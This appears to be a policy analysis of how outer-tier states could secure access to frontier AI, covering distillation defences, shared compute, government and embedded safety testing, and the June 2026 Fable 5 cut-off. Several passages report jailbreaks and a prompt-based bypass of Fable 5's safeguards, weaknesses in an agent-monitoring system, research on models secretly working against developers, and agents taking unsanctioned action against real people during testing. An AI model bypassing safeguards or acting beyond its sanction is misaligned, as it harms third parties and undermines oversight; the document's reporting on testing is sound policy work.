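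Even an accurate detector would mostly flag honest users if distillers were rare. Suppose 100 of a million users are distilling, and the detector catches 95% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 95 distillers and about 1,000 honest users. Investigators could clear many of the honest users by looking at several signs together, but this takes time, and some users, such as a clinic, can't wait a week to get their account back.

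Monitoring also misses some distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. A state would not need to buy such records if its national gateway saved all the answers its citizens received.

*Altered outputs.* The three agencies advise developers to make answers less useful to suspected distillers, for example by reducing the depth of reasoning or varying the style. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tested a related defence in *Antidistillation Sampling*. They adjusted the teacher model's choice of words so that a student model trained on its reasoning would learn poorly. Stronger adjustments protected the teacher better but made its answers less accurate.

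The agencies also suggest sending suspects to a weaker model without telling them. This would be one of the most worrying defences for an outer-tier state, because its hospitals could get worse advice without warning if it were wrongly suspected.

In June 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, passed suspected distillation requests to a weaker model and told the user. Users objected to a separate safeguard that secretly limited help with developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, as writing that it was "appalling" to lose access in "an under the table fashion". An update to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) records that Anthropic made this safeguard visible within days.

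In an apology quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had chosen a hidden safeguard because users can test a visible one until they find a way around it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and affect fewer honest users. That is an advantage, but a state that depends on a foreign model cannot tell whether a secret safeguard is narrow or broad.

*Contract terms.* Toner notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat distillation by competitors as a breach of their terms of service. A ban has little effect on a company that uses false accounts. It could work better on an outer-tier state, which is easy to identify and has a subscription to lose. The difficulty is deciding who judges an accusation. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a two-thirds vote can remove a country's good standing, and on some readings the United States has that many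 votes by itself. The core could then use an allegation of distillation to justify a cut-off it wanted for other reasons.

A treaty could reduce these disputes by allowing some distillation. IAPS reports that some companies already offer authorised distillation services to customers. An outer-tier state might have the right to make a small student model for its clinics and keep it after a cut-off, as long as it did not sell the model or give it to its army. The state would have a useful fallback and the core would lose little, although the core could do little to check how the government used the model.

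### Whether a student can go on without its teacher

A student model copies an existing model, so it starts out behind. IAPS cites the UK government's assessment that frontier capabilities double every four months and that leading Chinese open-weight models are about eight months behind. By these estimates, the Chinese models are two doublings behind, even though distillation has probably helped them. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect that the gap could grow rapidly if American developers could block distillation and kept their other advantages.

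A student model that loses access to its teacher's outputs keeps its abilities, and it can still improve by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed this with DeepScaleR, which began as the smallest of DeepSeek's student models. They trained it further on mathematics problems, with a computer checking its answers and no new solutions from a teacher. This raised its AIME score from 29% to 43%, and the computing cost about $4,500.

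DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a large model, by trial and error with no worked reasoning to start from, which raised its AIME score from 16% to 71%. The same approach took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only to 47%, so a state may need a very large base model to do without a teacher model. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that advancing the frontier may require more powerful base models and more training by trial and error.

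An outer-tier state that lost access could thus keep improving its student's mathematics or programming, if it still had enough chips and engineers. It would have more trouble with medicine, law or diplomacy, where answers often can't be checked quickly. Other teachers, including open-weight models, might help, but they may lag behind the one it lost.

This partial independence has mixed effects on the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model. A follower that can learn from the leader's answers remains a more credible competitor than one that only uses them, which gives the leader more reason to keep it satisfied. But the leader in their model can choose what to share, and a real supplier that feared distillation could keep its best models to itself.

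## Records of shared computing programmes

An outer-tier state needs processors to train a student model, or to keep improving one after a cut-off. A joint AGI project could meet this need by granting compute time. Scientists have shared supercomputers this way for decades, and the rules and records of their programmes show how much control users get.

### How researchers get time

INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme, gives out up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora, two of the world's fastest supercomputers. It measures this time in node-hours. A node is one of the thousands of linked computers, each with several processors, that make up each supercomputer.

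In its policies, INCITE (2024) describes a process for allocating computing time that takes most of a year. Between April and June, researchers propose projects and request node-hours. Outside scientists judge each project's merit, while technical experts check whether its software can use a very large machine efficiently. A committee of laboratory managers then chooses the winners, relying mainly on the scientists' rankings, and may reduce each project's hours to fit in more projects. The winners start in January and report on their progress, typically every quarter.

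Most awards on Frontier and Aurora are between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, equivalent to 57 to 228 nodes running all year. Frontier has more than 9,400 nodes, so 2 million node-hours is about 2.4% of its annual capacity.

The laboratories keep a lot of control after making an award. If a project uses far less time than expected, managers can give some of its hours to another team after talking to the lead researcher. A project that runs out of hours can keep submitting work, but at a lower priority. Multi-year projects must pass a yearly review, and INCITE has declined to renew some that made too little progress or changed their aims. Applicants can appeal if they think there was an error in the process. If they win, they still have to wait for time to become available, because INCITE keeps none in reserve.

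For 2026, INCITE received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours and made 75 awards, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2025), which runs Frontier. HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* reports 75 awards for 2024, from 108 proposals requesting 103.5 million node-hours. Demand grew by about a third in two years, while the number of awards stayed the same. About half of the 2026 proposals succeeded, but that figure probably includes renewals. In the past, only a quarter to a third of new proposals have won time.

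INCITE accepts applications from anywhere and doesn't require an American partner, but no foreign government gets a share of the programme's computing hours to distribute itself. If reviewers ranked all of a country's proposals too low, its researchers would get no hours, however important the work was to their government.

These refusals are weak evidence of how an outer-tier state would react to losing computing time. A chemist whose proposal fails can revise it and apply again next year, but a health ministry has to keep its clinics open while it waits. The applicants are also researchers who mostly want to publish, not governments that might one day compete with the United States.

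### Guaranteed hours in EuroHPC

EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, is a closer precedent because states share both the costs and the computing time. It has 37 participating states, according to EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). These are all 27 EU members and ten other countries.

Under the 2021 regulation behind the programme, published on EUR-Lex, the EU pays up to half the cost of the largest machines, or 35% for mid-range ones, and receives the same percentage of the computing time. The rest goes to the host country, or to a group of countries that share the costs and agree on how to divide the time.

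A participating state can benefit in two ways. If it helps pay for a machine, it gets computing hours that it can distribute itself. Otherwise, its researchers can apply for some of the EU's hours, usually through peer review, and may be turned down. An outer-tier state negotiating for "access to compute" should ask which of these it would get.

The ten countries outside the EU have some of the rights of a core tier. They vote on the conditions for using the EU's computing hours. These decisions need the European Commission's support and at least half of the participating states' votes. Under the 2021 rules, the ten countries can't host a machine or vote on which machines to buy or where to put them. They can help pay for one, which gives them a vote on its supplier and eventual sale in proportion to their contribution.

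Researchers outside the EU can apply for the EU's computing hours if their country is associated with certain EU funding programmes. For everyone else, the governing board decides case by case, taking the EU's interests into account.

Some rights in EuroHPC last longer than membership. The 2021 rules let a country that had helped pay for the programme's early machines keep its votes on them after leaving. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, British researchers could also still apply for time on several machines after Brexit, because Horizon 2020, an earlier EU research programme, had funded those machines and the withdrawal agreement protected British participation. A treaty for a joint AGI project could similarly attach rights to each machine a state had paid for, so that a later dispute wouldn't cancel those rights.

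Enforcing these rights would be harder in an AGI project. EuroHPC's agreements with its hosts give the EU's Court of Justice authority over disputes, which a core tier led by the United States would be unlikely to accept. Even in EuroHPC, the EU can demand direct access to the machines during emergencies, or when it considers this essential for its security and defence. A core tier with the same power could displace other users in a crisis, when they might need the machines most.

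EuroHPC has become more cautious about outsiders as its machines have grown. It is setting up 19 "AI factories" with free support for start-ups and other small companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026). But the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) says that even the most advanced of these factories will be suitable mainly for developing "middle-range" models. It says the next frontier models are expected to need at least three to four times as many of the most advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have.

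The planned "gigafactories" are meant to fill this gap. The EU will pay for up to 17% of a gigafactory's computing equipment, one or more participating states will at least match this, and a consortium that may include private companies will pay the rest. If the EU and the host country each paid 17%, together they would get 34% of the computing hours and the consortium would get 66%. The Commission and the funding countries must approve any agreement that would give foreign organisations access and might raise security concerns.

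### Computing programmes for AI

The United States has been more restrictive with its main AI computing programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), than with INCITE. NAIRR began as a pilot in 2024, and its users must work at American institutions in the United States, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This may simply reflect its purpose of strengthening American research, but it means scientists based abroad can compete for time on Frontier and not for time from NAIRR.

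The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects with the help of over 25 private partners, according to NSF, the US government's science funding agency. That total excludes unsuccessful applications, so it is weak evidence of how hard it is to get time. When a good proposal needs more time than the chosen machine can provide, the researchers may get only part of the time they requested or have to use a different machine. NSF is creating a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to take over from the pilot.

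Some of the pilot's users work on AI safety. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project that will let researchers study how large language models process information internally. Researchers with their own compute time can do this work on open-weight models without asking a frontier developer for access. Compute time doesn't let them inspect closed models, so it doesn't replace safety research access.

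The UK's AI Research Resource gives British researchers and smaller companies time on machines such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia processors. In 2025, the British government planned to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030.

India mostly subsidises processors that belong to private data-centre companies. By late 2025, its IndiaAI Mission offered about 38,000 of them at an average of around 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. It had also received more than 500 proposals to build Indian AI models and chosen about a dozen teams. The mission promised one of them, the start-up Sarvam AI, 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. This award is very large by the standards of academic programmes and shows that a government can concentrate processors on a few developers instead of spreading them among many researchers.

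### Telescope time in Chile

Chile has a guaranteed share of another expensive scientific resource, telescope time. Astronomers at Chilean institutions get 10% of the observing time on the Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a radio observatory that European, North American and East Asian partners built in northern Chile. Most other large international observatories in the country reserve about the same share.

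The European Southern Observatory started building telescopes in Chile in the 1960s, but Chilean astronomers gained a guaranteed share of its observing time only through an agreement in the mid-1990s. By then, the observatory was building its most ambitious telescope yet in the Atacama Desert, which has some of the best conditions for astronomy in the world.

The share depends on where astronomers work, not on their nationality, so it gives foreign astronomers a reason to take jobs at Chilean universities, where they face less competition for telescope time. Chile had a few dozen professional astronomers in the early 1990s and now has several hundred, including junior researchers, and many more universities teach astronomy. The guaranteed time probably contributed a lot to this growth, though the observatories also paid for jobs and equipment, and the Chilean economy grew quickly during the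 same period.

This is the most encouraging precedent for an outer-tier state because it suggests that a modest guaranteed share can build a country's expertise over decades. Chile's astronomers have become much better at using the observatories but have gained little control over what the observatories build next. Chile has been less successful at building its own large telescopes, and foreign institutions still design most of the major instruments.

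Chile also had unusual bargaining power. Its partners couldn't move a finished telescope, and few other places have such dry, clear skies. A country with cheap electricity might ask for compute time in return for hosting a data centre, but the core of an AGI project would have many more sites to choose from. The telescopes' owners also lose little when Chilean astronomers become more capable, whereas the core might see a more capable outer tier as a threat.

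### What 5% of a large machine would buy

Suppose that an outer-tier state receives 5% of a machine with 24,000 processors, about as many as Jupiter in Germany, EuroHPC's largest supercomputer. It has the equivalent of 1,200 processors running all year. Assume that each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, or about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum. In a year of roughly 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, the state's share provides

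1,200 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train Grok 4, the largest figure it had published as of September 2025. The state's annual share is about 3% of that. The table shows how long different projects would take using the whole share without interruption.

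| Project | Operations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 27 minutes |
| Repeating that run 1,000 times to test different safety methods | 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 19 days |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 months |
| A run the size of GPT-4's | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16 months |
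| A run the size of Grok 4's | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 33 years |

So 5% is plenty for fine-tuning and safety experiments, and enough for a mid-sized model built for the country's languages. Sarvam's chips would provide about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in six months at the same effective speed, which is more than this state would get in a year. Neither has enough compute for a frontier training run. Even the entire 24,000-processor machine would need about 20 months to match Grok 4's training.

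The share could also keep services running if the state lost API access. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> for a 70-billion-parameter model. Processors usually run much less efficiently when answering users than when training a model. At a tenth of the speed assumed above, the 1,200 processors could still produce about 30 billion tokens a day, or 10,000 each for three million people. This would be a useful fallback as long as the core didn't also cut off the compute time.

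It also matters when the state gets its hours. A project could deliver the same 5% by giving the state 1,200 processors all year or the whole machine for 18 days. The 18 days would be better for finishing a training run quickly, but useless for a clinic that needs answers every morning.

A fixed number of processors also loses value relative to the frontier. If the largest training runs quadrupled in size each year and the project didn't expand its machine, the state's share would fall from one thirty-third of a frontier run to less than one-hundredth within a year. The state could protect itself by negotiating for a percentage of all the project's computing power, including any machines the project builds later.

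### Limits on how states use their time

The core might let outer-tier states use its machines only if they agreed not to train frontier models. The state in the example would give up almost nothing by agreeing, since it couldn't complete a frontier run anyway. The rule would matter more if several states tried to pool their hours for a rival project. Ten states with 5% each could match Grok 4's training in about three years and four months.

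A lower limit could rule out much more. MAGIC's suggested ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations per training run equals about 24 days of the state's share. The state could still fine-tune models and run most safety experiments, but it couldn't train the 70-billion-parameter model in the table. If the ceiling later fell, as its designers intend, the state might eventually have hours that it wasn't allowed to use for any of the work it wanted to do.

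The core could check the size of a training run without reading the state's data, because the machine's operator needs to know how many processors each job uses and for how long. Checking jobs one at a time wouldn't be enough, because a state could divide a long run into several short jobs, each continuing from the model saved at the end of the last. The operator would have to add up related jobs, or limit the total time a state could spend on training.

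Enforcing a ban on military work or dangerous biology would require closer inspection, because two jobs of the same size can have different purposes. Scientists already accept some scrutiny. INCITE's reviewers, including some based abroad, read detailed descriptions of the proposed work, and most users of the EU's hours on EuroHPC machines have to openly share what they learn. INCITE also asks applicants to declare sensitive data and can't guarantee that information on its systems will be completely safe. Academics may not mind these conditions much, since they usually want to publish their results, but a ministry that uses patients' records to adapt a medical model would have far more to lose.

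INCITE lets companies keep their results to themselves if they pay the full cost of the computing. An AGI project could offer states a similar option, but payment wouldn't reassure core members who were worried about what those states were building.

Confidential computing might allow a compromise. Inspectors could approve the state's program in advance and use attestation to check that the state was running it. This would protect the patients' records, but inspectors could still miss a dangerous model, because the same training program can produce a harmless or a dangerous one depending on the data.

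If the conditions were too strict, the state might prefer to buy its own processors. At an assumed cost of $50,000 each, including the building and networking, 1,200 would cost $60 million, plus electricity and staff. Many governments could afford this, so a 5% share gives them little reason to join a project while chips are freely available. The share would be worth far more to a non-member under Forethought's draft treaty, which lists only members as able to buy frontier chips.

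## Records of safety testing by governments and outside researchers

A state needs the developer's permission to look closely for dangers in a closed model, even if it has its own compute time. That permission might cover testing a finished model, studying how it works internally, or taking part in decisions to train and release it. Governments have tested finished models since 2023, and in late 2026 a few private organisations began to study models from inside the companies that build them. No American developer has publicly offered a foreign government a vote on training or release.

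### Britain's access and its interruption

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Developers share their models with it voluntarily. AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

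The government reveals little about which models AISI gets early, or how early. When a parliamentarian asked in January 2026 whether four American developers had shared their newest models before release, AI minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament.

Britain's access became less certain in September. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. But later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.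 In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official says Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. This precaution is sensible for the United States but gives its partners less time to secure their own systems.

The White House reversed its policy in October after Narayan lobbied for access. He welcomed the change but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that he was due to argue in a speech that day that Britain should develop more technology itself to have a greater say. This suggests that even a favoured outsider wants more than permission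 to test. It doesn't prove that the interruption changed British policy, because ministers often want more domestic industry anyway.

On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated computer network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title solved the test in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra needed only 5 hours and 18 minutes and $50 worth of tokens, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, and AISI had expected the test to last for months.

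AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but its findings came out two weeks after OpenAI released the model. British officials used them to brief the prime minister and to urge organisations to reassess their defences. OpenAI says the released version has stricter safeguards, so the findings don't prove that the company should have waited. But British officials could have asked for a delay only as a request, since they had no power to require one.

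### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and their agreements with CAISI allow testing in classified facilities.

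An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary review for certain advanced models 30 days before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). If that review took all 30 days and foreign institutes had to wait for it to finish, they would receive a model on the day it was released.

The order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval for models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out. Ten days later, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. The government already had legal authority over the company, so it didn't need a veto in its testing agreements.

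The American centre has since become less useful to outsiders. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. An outer-tier state that relied on the core's testers could therefore stop receiving their reports, and it would need its own testers to know what it was missing.

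### The EU and the international network

The EU has legal powers that Britain lacks. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the EU's AI Office demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets the European Commission restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. The EU can use this power without taking part in training because developers want to sell to its large market. A withdrawal would stop use only in the EU, though a developer might change a model everywhere to keep its European customers.

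However, RUSI also finds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. According to Semafor, Anthropic denied EU regulators access to Mythos earlier in 2026, while OpenAI offered the EU its latest model and three Japanese banks reportedly got access to Mythos. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, although the company had just launched Mythos 5.1, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

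Developers may have been more open with AISI partly because it can't punish them. If so, an outer-tier state has to choose between a weak institute that sees models early and a strong regulator that sees them late. The evidence is thin, because Britain's unusually close security ties with the United States could also explain the openness. A treaty could avoid the problem by requiring developers to give both kinds of body access.

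Smaller countries have mostly worked through an international network of AI safety institutes, which had ten members in early 2025, including Kenya and Singapore. Its first joint exercises tested models that anyone could download, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. One exercise in 2025 covered ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were often slightly weaker outside English. The members learned to run comparable tests, but joining the network didn't give them a right to access closed models. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an arrangement under which developers could also choose whether to share their test results with the network.

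### Fixes without a veto

Government testing has made some models safer. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes deep access to their systems to test safeguards, as Whittaker describes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. The company fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that one bypass the institutes found had led it to restructure its safeguards.

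AISI also measures how long its testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting around a model's safety rules. This time rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement the companies would have made without AISI's advice.

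In all these cases the developer agreed with the testers or had little reason to object. A company loses far less by fixing a flaw in a day than by postponing a launch. No published case shows a government institute delaying a release against the developer's wishes.

In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked the British government what it could do to delay or prohibit a model that AISI considered a serious weapons risk. In its reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government mentioned procurement rules and laws on dangerous chemicals, but no power to stop a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants Britain to have a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

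In a Commons debate recorded by Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She didn't establish that AISI had tested this feature, so the failure might lie in what AISI tested rather than in its lack of a veto.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. These "embedded evaluators" could follow a model during training and talk to the people building it, which few outside testers can do.

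The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

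In October, Anthropic gave similar access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The table lists Anthropic's three levels of access, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them.

| Level | What evaluators see | What they can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons |
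| 2 | More information | Findings without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | As at level 2 | METR |

METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed, which is an improvement on earlier arrangements. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out.

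Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is too generous, because a bank can't choose its inspectors, and they report to a regulator that can punish the bank.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes the agreements' terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's safety tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's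 own researchers.

Restrictions on publication matter as much as access. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Mowshowitz thinks these projects are useful but fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, while two of them believe it was over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's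 *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right, but employees might now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

METR (2026) reports that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. According to CNA (2026), the companies that signed September's voluntary White House accord have also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December.

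Being founded abroad doesn't seem to disqualify a private evaluator, since Apollo and Faculty both started in London. But none of the evaluators the two companies have named is a government body. A foreign government's staff might also lose their places, because the June 2026 suspension covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Unless a joint project explicitly protected them, a similar order could remove every outer-tier evaluator.

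### Research that rivals can share

An outer-tier state could contribute to safety research as well as testing, but some kinds of research are safer to share than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. It finds that verification methods and shared protocols are the most suitable areas.

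Verification includes methods for checking how much computation a country has used for training. Both sides have to trust such a method, so each gains by helping to design it. The method also doesn't make anyone's model more capable. Protocols might set out how to report an accident or run a test. Two governments can agree on such protocols without seeing each other's models.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain useful instructions, and a dishonest developer could use the test to train its model to appear less capable. Reports of new jailbreaks are also dangerous to share until the developer has fixed them. A leaked report is easier to remedy than stolen weights, which can't be recalled, because the developer can still fix the jailbreak.

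Research on making models obey instructions can also make them more useful. Training models on people's preferences between answers, for example, began partly as safety research and later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. An outer-tier state that contributed to such work might strengthen the core's models without gaining any right to build its own. It would at least keep what its researchers had learned, which it could apply to open-weight models.

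### Adding testers and giving them a veto

More testers should find more faults. If each team has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, one team will miss it 70% of the time, but three independent teams will all miss it only 34% of the time (0.7³). Teams that use the same methods add less, so an outer-tier state would contribute most by testing what the core neglects, such as how the model behaves in that state's languages. The dangers of a frontier model also cross borders, so every country has a reasonable claim to test for them.

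Each new tester also adds risk. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. A core tier could reasonably require outer-tier institutes to work in secure facilities, even if that gave it more control over their work.

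States should also be careful not to read too much into a good result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that results often reveal little beyond the specific settings of a test. But the public may assume that a government which tested a model has approved it. METR faced a similar misunderstanding in its early years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's statement that it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments from developers. An outer-tier state that tests a model could likewise lend the project legitimacy, and then share the blame for a release it had no power to prevent.

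A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This fits the events of September 2026, when a contract with Anthropic might not have helped Britain against a request from the White House. A treaty for a joint AGI project could promise every member's institute the same model on the same day, a minimum testing period and the right to publish. It could also provide for pausing a release if institutes reported a danger that members had defined in advance.

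The core would probably refuse to let any single institute trigger a pause. If 30 institutes each had an independent 2% chance of raising a false alarm about a release, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup> = 45% of releases. Requiring three alarms would reduce this to about 2%. But an institute that was alone in discovering a real danger would have to persuade two others before the release went ahead.

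## The foreign access cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026, an order barred every foreigner from two models that Anthropic had already released. The interruption to Britain's testing access three months later affected only one institute and one unreleased model. The June order is the closest thing so far to a real test of output access without development rights, because organisations in many countries were using the models and had no part in making them.

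### Choosing who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. It offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers got similar tools. The programme began with about 50 partners, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026).

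Organisations left out had reason to worry. The American consultancy Booz Allen says one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months (unwire.hk, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞*, 2026).

The contrast between AISI and the EU's regulators showed that allies did not get equal treatment. Three Japanese banks reportedly got access after a meeting between the US Treasury secretary and Japan's prime minister. Diplomacy may have helped them, though Semafor doesn't show that the meeting was the reason. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that no European bank had access to Mythos by mid-June.

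India initially had no partners. Nasscom, its software industry association, reportedly argued to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. In early June Anthropic extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). The cut-off came less than two weeks later, so some of these new partners can barely have started work by then.

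### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed this information to the government.

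At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that evening.

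Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out two weeks earlier. The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so on a strict reading it didn't affect Mythos Preview either.

### The government's reasons and the company's objections

The government has not published a full explanation, so the available account of its reasons comes from officials and reporters. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 because it could be dangerous, and the public version was the same model with safeguards. If people could bypass those safeguards, restricting Mythos 5 might achieve little. Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the administration was worried about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern.

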